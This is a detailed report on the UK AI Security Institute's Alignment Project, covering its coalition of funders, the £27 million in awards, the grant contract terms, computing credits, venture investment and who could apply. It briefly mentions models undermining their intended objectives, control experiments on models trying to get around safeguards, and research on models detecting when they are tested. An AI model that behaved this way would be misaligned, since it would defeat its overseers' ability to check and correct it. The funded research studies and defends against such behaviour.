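# What the Alignment Project offered applicants: grants, computing credits and venture investment

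## What is the Alignment Project, and can anyone apply now?

Applications to the Alignment Project are closed. It is an international fund for AI alignment research, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its only funding round so far opened in July 2025 and led to awards for 60 projects. By 13 August 2026, AISI had posted a notice on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It did expect to run further academic grant programmes, and it directed readers to its grants page for news of them.

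Anyone who follows that advice will need to check the dates, because a closed scheme can look open. At the end of May 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page described two older schemes and no successor to the Project. Systemic Safety Grants had closed after the institute selected 20 projects. The Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security, had a closing date of 1 August 2025, according to the official notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's listing of public contracts. It still looked open because the page kept its application instructions and an invitation to a June webinar, which had taken place in 2025. In October 2026 the institute's home page still announced no new grant programme.

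### What the fund is for

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and avoid harmful behaviour. It includes keeping them under human oversight and control as they become more capable.

AISI is a government research organisation with more than 100 technical staff. It evaluates the risks that advanced AI poses to national security and public safety, works on ways to reduce them, and informs policymakers of its findings. When it launched the Project, it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which no longer exists but is named throughout the Project's paperwork. On 21 July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap DSIT and share out its functions, as reported in MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Under the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, responsibility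 for AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The rest of DSIT's work went to the Cabinet Office and two other departments, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page. In October, AISI's home page still placed it inside DSIT.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) argued for a new fund because alignment research was, in its view, falling behind the systems it is meant to make safe. The Project's site said that today's methods of training and controlling AI would probably not be enough for more powerful systems, and that researchers had already seen signs of models undermining their intended objectives in small experiments. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called the problem "urgent and under-resourced" in the UK government's launch press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard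 AI development*. Ministers also had a commercial motive, since they regarded distrust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and expected progress on alignment to reduce it and help keep Britain competitive.

*UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Transformer's news report on the launch, gives some idea of how little funding the field had. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main backer, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. The Project started with £15 million (about $20 million), which made it a substantial new funder, although this was a one-off sum and Open Philanthropy's was for a single year. The Project was much smaller than Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder of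 ambitious research that also joined the Project.

AISI advertised three kinds of support. Grants would typically range from £50,000 to £1 million per project, with larger awards possible. Computing credits, including up to £5 million from Amazon Web Services (AWS), would let researchers run experiments most universities cannot afford. Private investors would put venture capital into companies building commercial alignment products, in exchange for part ownership. AISI's researchers would also advise the projects.

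In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for work on either of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. It divided the work by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, with fields ranging from computational complexity and cryptography to economics and cognitive science. AISI was also open to non-technical work and to problems it had not listed, as long as the proposal addressed one of the two questions. The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, was also addressed to newcomers, including researchers who "may have never considered this topic before".

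### Who pays

AISI leads a coalition of governments, companies, philanthropies and investors, which grew between the launch and the first awards.

| | At launch, July 2025 | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | AISI; UK Research and Innovation; ARIA; Canadian AI Safety Institute; Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | AI Safety Institute of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
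| AI and cloud companies | AWS; Anthropic | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

Neither AISI nor the government published figures for most of these members' contributions when announcing the coalition. The largest publicly disclosed contribution is OpenAI's. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced that OpenAI had committed $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, with Renaissance Philanthropy helping to administer the grant. OpenAI argued for funding outside researchers because independent teams can pursue theoretical and speculative ideas that do not fit a large laboratory's plans, and some of those ideas may matter a great deal if today's dominant methods stop working. National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's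 AI alignment coalition* noted that Microsoft's contribution is undisclosed.

AWS supplies computing, but it is less clear whether Anthropic does too. Transformer reported that Anthropic would also provide computing resources, while the government's launch announcement mentioned only AWS as a provider of computing. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, refers to a computing budget "with AWS and other providers".

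The Project appears to be a set of separate budgets that share a call for proposals. Canada pledged C$1 million through CIFAR, a research charity funded by both government and private money. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects each received C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, along with computing resources and expert support. That comes to C$660,000 for the first year, and C$1.32 million if CIFAR extends all four. CIFAR funded them under the research programme it already runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In its answers to applicants, the AI Security Institute distinguished the projects it would fund directly from those other coalition members would fund, and explained that only certain funders would take applications from companies.

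AI companies help pay for this research into the safety of their own kind of product, so it matters who directs the money. OpenAI said its grant did not influence the existing selection process and only allowed more of the already vetted proposals to go ahead. A board of seven outside advisers guides the Project's research direction, and some have ties to the companies and projects involved. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the first 60 grants. AISI has said that expert reviewers and a moderation board choose the projects, and has not said that the advisers have a vote.

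### What the £27 million counts

The government launched the Project with "over £15 million". The AI Security Institute announced £12 million more in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the increase, and Microsoft and other backers contributed the remaining £6.4 million or so. The announcement doesn't give their individual shares.

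No published source states whether these totals include computing credits and venture investment as well as cash. If the £5 million of AWS credits was part of the original £15 million, the cash available at launch could have been closer to £10 million.

The better evidence suggests that the stated funding was cash alone. AISI told applicants in 2025 that it had £15 million "available for distribution to awarded research proposals", and it covered the computing budget and the investors' money in a separate answer. Kanishka Narayan, then the AI minister, similarly said in a written answer of March 2026 that the funding consortium was "distributing up to £27m for research projects" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither statement rules out credits, since a funder can distribute those to research projects too.

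A Canadian report, on the other hand, weakly suggests that some of the launch total was computing credits and venture investment. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported that the coalition had committed C$29 million in all, and named AWS and the Safe AI Fund, a venture firm, among those committing it. This is almost certainly the launch total in Canadian dollars, because BetaKit gave the £1 million grant ceiling as C$1.8 million, and at that rate C$29 million is about £16 million. The inference assumes that AWS and the Safe AI Fund contributed to that total, and did so in their usual forms, credits and investment. BetaKit may only have been naming members of the coalition.

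Official descriptions also vary on how much of the money AISI has committed. In February 2026 AISI described the £27 million as "available", and a fortnight later the minister said "up to". As of August, according to the Project's website, AISI and its partners had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The earlier wording would allow for a lower figure.

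### From the first call to the closure notice

The UK government announced the Project and opened applications on 30 July 2025, with a deadline of 10 September. AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome in November. The government publicly announced the awards and the new backers on 19 February 2026, timed for the close of the AI Impact Summit in India. According to its press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first awards went to 60 projects across eight countries. AISI had received more than 800 applications.

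OpenAI wrote that its grant would increase the number of projects the coalition could fund "in the current round", so at least that part of the new £12 million was not reserved for later applicants.

The government and the AI Security Institute (AISI) promised in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. In March, AISI still said in its research agenda that it expected applications to reopen then. The summer round did not open, and by 13 August AISI had replaced the promise with the current notice. AISI gave no reason for the change in the notice, and there appears to be no official explanation elsewhere.

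The notice does not end the Project. AISI said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but neither ruled one out nor promised one for 2027. The notice refers to further "academic" grant programmes, whereas the first call was also open to charities and companies. AISI has not indicated whether those applicants would be eligible again.

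## What did a grant pay for, and on what terms?

A grant, typically between £50,000 and £1 million in total, paid for a research project's staff, computing, travel and overheads. The money went to the host organisation, the university, charity or company that employed the lead applicant. Hosts normally had to spend their own money first and claim it back monthly, which a small charity may not be able to do.

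### Grant sizes

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the size of each award would depend on the amount requested and the reasons for it, the length of the project, the type of organisation and its technical needs. The institute told applicants that a large request would not hurt their chances if they could justify it.

At one point the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offered grants of up to £1 million "and in some cases, more" on the Project's website. By August 2026 AISI was describing the 2025 grants as ranging from £50,000 to £1,000,000, and mentioned larger projects only as something the funders might consider in future. That suggests none of the 2025 grants exceeded £1 million. But the figures match the advertised range exactly, so AISI may have repeated it without checking the smallest and largest awards.

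The mean award of about £450,000 may include computing credits as well as cash. If the £27 million total includes the £5 million of AWS credits, the average cash grant was closer to £370,000. The AI Security Institute gave no sums for individual projects when it announced the awards.

The clearest published figures are for the four Canadian awards, which were C$165,000 each. Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where two of the winners work, reports the same sum. At the exchange rate BetaKit used, each award is worth about £92,000, or a fifth of the mean grant. The awards were small partly because CIFAR's budget was small. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) describes the C$1 million as a ceiling. If it was, CIFAR could afford a second year for only two of the four projects.

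One award funded directly by DSIT looks much larger. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, announced a grant that fully supports five full-time researchers for two years, but did not publish the amount. At an assumed £50,000 per researcher per year, the grant would come to £500,000.

### How long a project could last

AISI gave applicants conflicting advice on how long projects should last. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* gave the expected length as four to six months. In its answers to applicants, AISI recommended four to six months only for projects it funded directly, though not as a strict limit, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. At the webinar in August 2025, one applicant gave the duration as "4-18" months, and AISI answered the rest of the question without correcting the figure.

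The shorter range does not fit the grants very well. Over six months, a team would have to spend £75,000 a month from an average grant, or £167,000 a month from a £1 million grant, which is a lot for most academic teams. DSIT itself gave the ELLIS Institute a two-year award, so it did not limit its own projects to six months.

Still, the assumption that projects would be short affected the grant terms. DSIT's example Grant Funding Agreement, the contract between the funder and the host, has a payment schedule with six monthly instalments. AISI also said it would not fund long-term capital spending because the projects were short.

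The AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted projects to begin within about two weeks of signing the agreement. This worried applicants, because few universities can recruit a researcher that quickly. AISI replied that they could allow time for recruitment in their timetable or ask for a later start, such as March 2026. A grant could also support a PhD student, but only for work on the project during its funded period, not for a whole four-year doctorate.

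Under DSIT's agreement, a project that had not begun within three months of its official start date was in default, so a host with a late start needed the right dates in its contract.

### Which costs were eligible

AISI divided eligible costs into five categories.

| Category | What the grant could pay for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Salaries, employer taxes and pension contributions; contractors; project managers | Time spent directly on the project, with records to prove it |
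| Materials and minor equipment | Consumables, research supplies, hardware | More than half of an item's use must be for the project; the host deducts any resale value |
| Licences and access | Software, datasets, cloud computing | Essential to the research and in proportion to its length |
| Travel and subsistence | Fieldwork, and meetings with AISI or collaborators | Receipts for everything; no ordinary commuting |
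| Overheads | A share of rent, utilities, administration and shared IT | The host's own overheads only, not those of its collaborators |

Hosts could claim no overheads, claim a flat 20% of their labour costs, or calculate their actual overheads and submit the calculation for AISI to check. The flat rate needed no further documents, which made the review faster, but a host whose real overheads were higher would have to cover the difference.

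UK AISI would not pay for contingencies, so a host could not budget for an overrun. It would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. It also excluded lobbying, gifts, fines, carbon offsetting and any VAT the host could reclaim. A founder could not use a grant to set up a new organisation, since company registration, legal fees and a website for the new entity were ineligible. Universities that already received public money for patent costs could not claim those costs again.

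Under DSIT's agreement, a research grant could also pay for publishing results, holding science events, advising the government and preparing proposals for future research grants. It could not pay for "petitioning" for additional funding, but the agreement does not define how that differs from preparing a proposal.

AISI told applicants that they could buy equipment, but DSIT's agreement rules out acquiring assets, including equipment, unless the covering letter says the grant is for capital spending. A host that needed hardware would have been wise to get it named in that letter. Spending from before the agreement began was also ineligible unless DSIT had agreed to it in writing.

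### Following one monthly claim

A hypothetical 12-month project starting on 1 December 2025 might budget £200,000 for salaries, £40,000 for overheads at the flat 20% rate, £30,000 for cloud access and £10,000 for travel. The total is £280,000, or about £23,300 a month if the host spends it evenly.

Under DSIT's agreement, the host had to submit each claim by the tenth working day of the following month. DSIT then paid within 30 days of approving it. The table tracks the December claim, assuming the host submits it on the last permitted day, DSIT approves it at once and payment takes the full 30 days.

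| Date | Event | Spent so far | Received so far | Host's own money tied up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | First month ends | £23,300 | £0 | £23,300 |
| 15 January | Host submits the December claim and DSIT approves it | £35,000 | £0 | £35,000 |
| 14 February, before payment | Payment for December is due | £58,300 | £0 | £58,300 |
| 14 February, after payment | DSIT has paid for December | £58,300 | £23,300 | £35,000 |
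| Mid-March, before payment | Payment for January is due | £81,700 | £23,300 | £58,300 |

So the host has to cover about two and a half months of costs, or about £58,000, before it receives any money. Spending continues while it waits for each later payment, so on these assumptions it needs about a fifth of the whole grant as working capital until the project ends. Around £8,000 of the £58,000 is overheads, much of which an established university would be paying anyway.

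A host could shorten the wait by claiming in the first days of January. But DSIT set itself no deadline for approving claims, and each month of delay would tie up another £23,300.

Before paying a claim, DSIT also had to be satisfied that the host had carried out the work and already paid for it. A cloud bill that the host had received but not yet paid would probably have had to wait for the next claim. The host had to report progress against milestones too, and DSIT could refuse to pay a claim that was late, incomplete or missing documents.

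Monthly payment was an improvement on the original terms of AISI's earlier Challenge Fund, which paid researchers only when they finished. AISI switched that fund to monthly payments in arrears because of applicants' feedback, as it explained in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*.

In exceptional circumstances, AISI would consider a single advance payment, depending on need, and would write it into the agreement. AISI did not say how large the payment could be. In the invented project, an advance of £58,000 would cover the gap. If the host still had unspent money when the government's financial year ended on 31 March, DSIT could ask for it back within 30 days.

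Hosts outside the UK also took on currency risk. They had to convert their budgets into pounds when they applied, and DSIT fixed the grant in pounds. If the pound then fell against their own currency, the grant would pay for less work.

### What the host agreed to

DSIT published its example agreement so that applicants could see the terms beforehand. The template is not very polished. Many of its cross-references point to a non-existent "paragraph 0", and a drafter's query about whether to change the list of defaults is still in the margin. The versions that hosts signed may therefore differ in detail. The AI Security Institute told applicants that the agreement was "typically not negotiable", and they had two weeks to sign it.

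Even after the agreement was signed, DSIT would not release any money until the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, had approved the grant, unless DSIT waived that condition in writing. AISI hoped hosts would start work within two weeks of signing, so a host that did could be paying staff before the approval arrived.

DSIT could change the scope of the work or the amount of the grant by giving reasonable written notice, but the host could not change the work on its own. DSIT planned to review each grant every month, and after a review it could raise or cut the funding, set new performance measures or require the host to fix problems.

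AISI had told applicants that they could have other funders if they declared them, but the agreement was stricter. The host had to notify DSIT before it received or used any match funding, which is money from a third party towards the same project's costs, and could not accept the money if DSIT refused.

#### Ending the grant early

Either side could end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). DSIT's standard notice period appears to have been three months, which it shortened in the covering letter. DSIT would not pay redundancy costs.

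Suppose DSIT gave notice on the invented project at the end of the fourth month. Funding would stop about a month and a half later, with six and a half months still to run. If the host had given its researchers 12-month contracts that it could not end early, it would owe up to £108,000 in salaries that no grant would cover. The agreement was with the host, so the funder would also terminate it if the lead applicant moved to another university, and the grant would not transfer.

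Default was more serious, because DSIT could then require the host to repay, within 30 days, some or all of the money it had received. Default included misusing the grant, giving misleading information in the application, and failing to make progress that DSIT considered satisfactory. The last condition is uncomfortable for research, where a project can fail without anyone having done anything wrong. But if DSIT thought the host could fix the problem, it had to explain what was wrong and allow a reasonable time to fix it. AISI also told applicants that if they could not finish a project, a formal review would decide what happened next, and that they might have to return part of the grant unless they had valid reasons.

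#### Audits and liability

DSIT and the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, could inspect the host's use of the grant during the project and for up to seven years afterwards. The host had to keep its invoices and accounts for that long. It also had to provide independent assurance each year that it had spent the grant properly, but it could pay the auditor's fee from the grant.

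The host had to have insurance and indemnify DSIT against claims arising from the project. DSIT limited its own liability to paying the grant money it owed.

#### Who owns the results

The host owned any intellectual property it produced and kept what it already owned. In return, it gave DSIT a free, worldwide and irrevocable licence, which DSIT could pass on to others. The licence's stated purpose was to support other projects, but the permitted uses were very broad and included publishing the material and selling products that contain it.

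This would matter little to a team that planned to give its results away. The ELLIS Institute researchers, for example, are studying whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them, and they intend to release their benchmarks and code openly. It would matter more to a team that hoped to sell its results, because DSIT could let a competitor use them.

The licence may cover even more than DSIT intended, because DSIT defined the licensed material as everything the host produced during the funding period. Read literally, that definition could include a university's unrelated research. Another clause leaves ownership of unrelated work with the host, but the licence itself doesn't exclude that work.

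### Did the grant cover everything?

UK AISI promised to cover "100% of the eligible costs" of a project. But DSIT's agreement calls the grant "a contribution only" and makes the host responsible for finding any other resources it needs.

The two statements are compatible if "eligible" costs are only those AISI had approved. AISI did not require hosts to contribute a fixed share, and it would pay every approved cost in full, up to the maximum in the agreement. The host had to cover anything else. If the invented project spent £300,000, the host would have to find the extra £20,000 unless AISI agreed to a request for more. If the host had chosen the flat rate and its real overheads were £60,000, it would have to find another £20,000. It would also bear the cost of waiting to be paid.

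### Other funders and small hosts

These contract terms applied to projects that DSIT funded. Other members of the coalition could use their own agreements, and DSIT warned applicants that the conditions might differ. Rules on publishing results could also vary between funders. Little is public about these other agreements. Brooks gave the size and length of CIFAR's awards but not their payment terms. OpenAI said that Renaissance Philanthropy was helping to administer its contribution, but not whether the projects OpenAI paid for would sign a different contract.

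A small host might be able to manage a grant from one funder but not from another. A charity with £30,000 in the bank could not run the invented project on DSIT's normal payment schedule, even though the grant would eventually repay its eligible costs. Nor could it take out a loan to cover the gap without DSIT's consent, which was required for any borrowing connected with the grant. Its best options were to ask for the advance payment before signing, or to have a larger organisation act as host. AISI was open to the second arrangement for independent researchers, whom it expected to pair with an organisation that would receive and manage the money.

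## What were the computing credits and the venture investment?

Successful applicants were not guaranteed computing credits or venture investment. There appears to be no public record of how many credits the projects used or whether any company received an investment.

UK AISI gave differing accounts of what recipients would get. In its guidance and in the government's official grants listing, it told applicants that "as a recipient you will receive" funding, computing and venture capital. Some applicants may therefore have expected more than was on offer, since taken literally this meant venture capital even for a university mathematician with no company. Two pages later in the guidance, AISI described a package fitted to each project that "may include" cash, compute credits and expert support, and did not mention venture capital. When an applicant at the August 2025 webinar asked how the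 computing and investment offers would work, AISI replied that applicants could request hardware from a computing budget and that companies "may" receive investment. The conditional version is more believable, because AISI gave it in reply to a direct question.

### How far would £5 million of credits go?

The UK government's launch offer included up to £5 million of AWS credits for the whole Project. If AISI had divided the full amount equally among the 60 projects, each would have received about £83,000 in credits, a little under a fifth of the average award.

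Most of that would probably have gone on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, which cloud companies rent out by the hour. AWS's prices depend on the chip, the region and how the customer books it. At an assumed price of £4 per GPU-hour, the sum is:

- £5,000,000 ÷ 60 projects = £83,300 per project
- £83,300 ÷ £4 = about 20,800 GPU-hours
- 20,800 ÷ 8 GPUs = 2,600 hours, or about 108 days

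So a team could run a server with eight GPUs day and night for three and a half months. It could run the server for seven months at £2 per GPU-hour, or for less than two at £8. That is useful for adjusting and testing openly available models of moderate size, but far too little to train a leading model from scratch.

An equal split would have made little sense, because the projects' computing needs differ so much. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project led by Ben Van Roy that will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous AI system. This work may need hardly any computing. The AI Security Institute says another Stanford team, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, plans to test a new training method "at meaningful scale", which probably means many training runs. If only 20 of the 60 projects had needed credits,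 the pool would have provided £250,000 each, or 62,500 GPU-hours at the same assumed price.

AWS expected researchers to use the credits to stress-test the safety of models and to run control experiments, which test whether safeguards still hold when a model tries to get around them. The AI Security Institute told applicants they could ask for dedicated hardware (machines reserved for one customer) if they needed it for security or safety and the request was in proportion to the project.

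On 13 August 2025, four weeks before applications closed, AISI also said it would explain later how it would allocate the AWS credits. There appears to be no later public explanation. A team that needed, say, £80,000 of computing therefore had to either include it in the cash budget and risk looking expensive, or leave it out and hope for credits. The expression of interest had no separate field for computing, only a budget narrative of up to 200 words, but shortlisted teams could revise their budgets later.

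### Cloud credits and API credits

By August 2026, the AI Security Institute was advertising "dedicated cloud computing and API credits" on the Project's website and no longer named AWS as the source. Cloud computing credits and API credits support different research.

A team can use cloud credits to rent a machine and run a model on it. If the model's developer has released it for download, the team can retrain it, alter it or examine its internal workings. API credits let a team send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. The team usually cannot examine the model's internal workings, but it can study the most capable commercial systems, which their developers do not release for download. A project on whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them, like the one at the ELLIS Institute, could make good use of API credits, while a project on how a model represents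 information internally would need cloud credits.

It is not clear who supplied the API credits. Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious candidates, since both belong to the coalition and sell API access to their models. Transformer reported that Anthropic would provide computing but did not say what kind. OpenAI called its own contribution a grant. It also said that projects might get "optional access to compute resources", but it was describing the Project as a whole and did not say that it would provide any of the computing itself.

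Microsoft's contribution could be cash, credits or both. In February 2026 the UK government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had pledged "new funding", which suggests cash, but later in the announcement it referred only to "support from Microsoft and others". Microsoft runs one of AWS's largest competitors, so it could easily have given cloud credits. Credits from Microsoft would also fit AISI's earlier reference to providers other than AWS, but that was six months before the government announced that Microsoft had joined.

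### Credits or cash for computing?

A team could also pay for cloud computing out of its grant, but the host then had to pay the bill and reclaim the money from DSIT. The invented project in the previous section had £30,000 for cloud access in its £280,000 budget. If AWS donated credits to cover this, it would deduct the team's usage from the credits instead of billing the host. The grant could then be £30,000 smaller, or the team could ask to spend the money on staff. The host would also need about £6,000 less of its own money to keep the project going between payments.

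The host could not use the credits and also claim their value from the grant, because UK AISI excluded contributions in kind from eligible costs.

Cash is still more flexible. Researchers can spend credits only with the company that issues them, usually before an expiry date, and can't use them to pay the engineer who sets up the experiments. Credits also tend to cost the donor less than their face value, because a cloud company counts them at the prices it charges customers. A pool of £5 million in AWS credits probably cost AWS less than £5 million in cash would have, and was probably worth less to the researchers.

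### Investment for companies, grants for everyone else

Universities and non-profits would typically receive grants, the AI Security Institute told applicants, while companies might receive investment instead.

In practice, the division was less clear. Applicants did not choose a route on the form. AISI said they would select their type of organisation, such as "Limited Company", but it told university applicants to register as either a limited or a non-limited company, so AISI could not tell businesses from universities by that answer alone. It also limited public subsidies for organisations that sell goods or services, which suggests that some of these organisations could receive grants.

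The Safe AI Fund, the venture fund of former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, has the clearest published terms of any investor in the coalition. According to McKay, in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, it makes initial investments of $100,000 through a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares to investors. A SAFE often has a valuation cap, which is the highest company value that can be used to calculate how many shares the investor gets.

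An online listing called *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* gives the cap as $10 million. The listing carries a notice that AI wrote its text, but Superscout, an investor directory, gives the same figure and specifies a "post-money" cap, meaning that the $10 million includes the fund's investment. On those terms, the fund's $100,000 would get it 1% of the company. If the next investors valued the company at $5 million, the fund would get about 2%. Those investors' new shares would then reduce everyone's percentage.

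The table compares this investment with a grant of the same size on DSIT's terms, for a company that the founders otherwise own outright. It leaves out the effect of later investors.

| | $100,000 grant | $100,000 from the Safe AI Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership given up | None | About 1%, or more if the company's value is below the cap |
| When the money arrives | Monthly, after the company has spent it | Normally at the start |
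| What it can pay for | Approved research costs | The general costs of building the business |
| If the company fails | It may have to return part of the grant | The fund loses its money |
| If the company later sells for $50 million | The founders keep $50 million | The founders keep $49.5 million and the fund gets $500,000 |

The investment looks cheap in this example, but the fund, unlike a research funder, needs a company that could become valuable, and much alignment research has no paying customers. Ralston, in *Accelerating Safely*, offers founders weekly office hours and help with finding customers and raising more capital. That would be of little use to a team that wants to prove a theorem and publish it. The AI Security Institute also warned that projects with venture backing might face extra considerations before publishing commercial or sensitive information.

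### Which members of the coalition invest?

The Safe AI Fund mainly backs American start-ups but is open to others, so British and European founders could apply.

Halcyon Futures both invests and gives grants. Its founder, Mike McCormick, calls it "a nonprofit and VC firm" in Founder Lodge's directory entry, *Halcyon Futures*. *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes his work as making grants, investing and starting new projects. Halcyon does not appear to have published standard investment terms, so a founder seeking investment could not have known in advance what stake it would want.

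Even less is known about Sympatico Ventures. It appears from its name to be a venture firm, and UK AISI counts venture capital among the Project's backers, but nothing seems to be public about what it invests in or on what terms. It joined after the first round had closed, so first-round applicants could not have known about it when they applied.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives grants, though its name suggests an investment fund. A company that wanted to sell shares would therefore have had no reason to approach it. The fund pools charitable donations to reduce the risk of catastrophes from advanced AI. According to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, it has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, a profile of the fund's manager, describes him as a grantmaker.

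An outside description on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, put the range of funding higher than the investors' published terms. Alex HT wrote that the Project could provide anything from "a $100k pre-seed up to $1-2m". Pre-seed money is a start-up's first outside investment. The lower figure matches the Safe AI Fund's standard offer and probably came from it, since the post named Ralston as a collaborator. The upper figure is harder to explain, but it may refer to the £1 million grant ceiling, which was about $1.3 million, with some allowance for larger awards. The post also listed Google DeepMind as a collaborator, although the company was not in the coalition and its only visible link was an employee on the advisory board. The post is weak evidence of what any investor was prepared to pay.

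### Did anyone receive them?

There is some evidence that projects received computing resources. CIFAR said its four Canadian awards came with them but did not name the provider, so they may not have been AWS credits. The AI Security Institute gave no figures for credits when it announced the 60 awards. Stanford MS&E and Amii mentioned only grants when they announced their researchers' awards, but universities rarely list cloud credits in their news, so this is only weak evidence that the researchers received none.

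There is less evidence of venture investment. In a February 2026 press release, the UK government described the Project as a combination of grants, computing and mentorship from scientists at the AI Security Institute (AISI), and did not mention venture capital. That could mean that no investment had taken place, or only that the press release was about research grants. AISI was still advertising venture capital on the Project's website in August.

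The list of awardees does not show whether any project received venture investment. AISI calls all 60 "grant awardees", so the list might leave out investments, and a company on it might have received a grant. The three projects that AISI describes in detail belong to universities and a non-profit. An announcement from an investor or a start-up that credited the Project would be better evidence. There does not appear to be one, but young companies often keep their first investments private.

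Founders can pitch to the Safe AI Fund through its own website, according to Superscout. They did not need to apply to the Project first, so even an investment by the fund in an alignment company would not show that the Project had arranged it.

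## Who could apply, and how were projects chosen?

Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply to round 1. AISI rejected about seven in eight applications on the basis of a short first-stage form.

### Which organisations were eligible?

A researcher led each application, but the host organisation had to qualify. UK AISI accepted three kinds:

- An academic institution, meaning one that could receive money from its own country's research funding agency, such as the National Science Foundation in the United States.
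- A non-profit, meaning a legal entity that works for a public or social benefit and has registered as such in its own country.
- A for-profit, meaning a primarily commercial organisation. Companies faced additional terms, which depended on the funder.

Applicants could be of any nationality. The AI Security Institute carried out due diligence on every host, checking its legal registration and finances and screening it with Spotlight, a government tool for vetting grant applicants. The institute would reject an application if it found signs of fraud or financial instability.

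Several organisations could apply together if the lead applicant's host was eligible. Collaborators did not have to work for the host and could be individual consultants, but the host was responsible for them. Hosts and researchers could submit any number of distinct applications. A researcher would have to show enough capacity to run the projects at the same time if more than one succeeded.

### Could PhD students and independent researchers apply?

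The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host for the whole funding period. PhD students with such a contract, which is common in the Netherlands, could lead a project. Universities in many countries do not employ their PhD students, so most could join only as collaborators. If a student without a contract led a shortlisted proposal, AISI would ask the team to name an employed member as leader instead.

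The guidance for independent researchers was more confusing. At the August 2025 webinar, the AI Security Institute said they could apply and "may be matched with a host organisation" to administer the grant, decided case by case. In another answer, it said it would "usually" pair them with one. But the application form asked for the organisation's name and registration number, and applicants had to confirm that they had authority to begin the application on its behalf, which someone without a host could not truthfully do.

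Finding a host would not by itself have satisfied the employment rule, since an organisation can administer a grant for someone it does not employ. The host could have hired the researcher for the length of the project, because salaries were an eligible cost, or the researcher could have worked as a consultant on a project led by one of the host's employees. AISI did not say when it would match people with hosts or which organisations were willing to host, so arranging a host before applying was much safer.

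AISI was more open to people new to alignment than to people new to research. When asked about career changers, it replied that approval was less likely without evidence of "successfully delivering work in the field". It did not say whether "the field" meant alignment or the applicant's own discipline. The second reading fits the call better, since AISI wanted economists and mathematicians who had never worked on alignment.

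### Subsidy rules for organisations that sell goods or services

UK law limits the subsidies that public bodies can give to businesses. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, an organisation can count as an "enterprise" if it offers goods or services on a market, even if it is not a company. The AI Security Institute said, for example, that a research body that sells AI models might be an enterprise, but a university doing fundamental research without commercial sales would not be.

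An enterprise could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 over the last three fiscal years in "minimal financial assistance", a category of smaller public subsidies exempt from most of the Act's requirements. AISI's wording covered only past grants, but under the Act a new grant in this category also counts towards the limit. So a company that had already received £200,000 could have taken only another £115,000, far below the advertised £1 million. The limit presumably did not apply to grants from the coalition's private members, because a subsidy must come from public resources.

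DSIT's own agreement also required the work it funded to be "research-based and non-commercial". The host had to ensure that the grant did not subsidise its other activities. A company that sells AI testing software, for example, could have used a grant to study why models behave differently under test, but not to build the next version of its product. If a court or tribunal ordered a grant to be recovered for breaking the subsidy rules, that would also count as a default.

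Under these rules, a company could apply with a research project that was separate from its product. A start-up whose research was also its product would have been better suited to venture investment.

### The first stage: an expression of interest

Applicants began by confirming that they were eligible, and could not continue otherwise. They then wrote three short statements, and the online form enforced the word limits set out by UK AISI:

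| Statement | Word limit |
|---|---|
| The problem, why it mattered, the proposed solution and what was new about it | 500 |
| Deliverables and timeline | 500 |
| Budget and the reasons for it | 200 |

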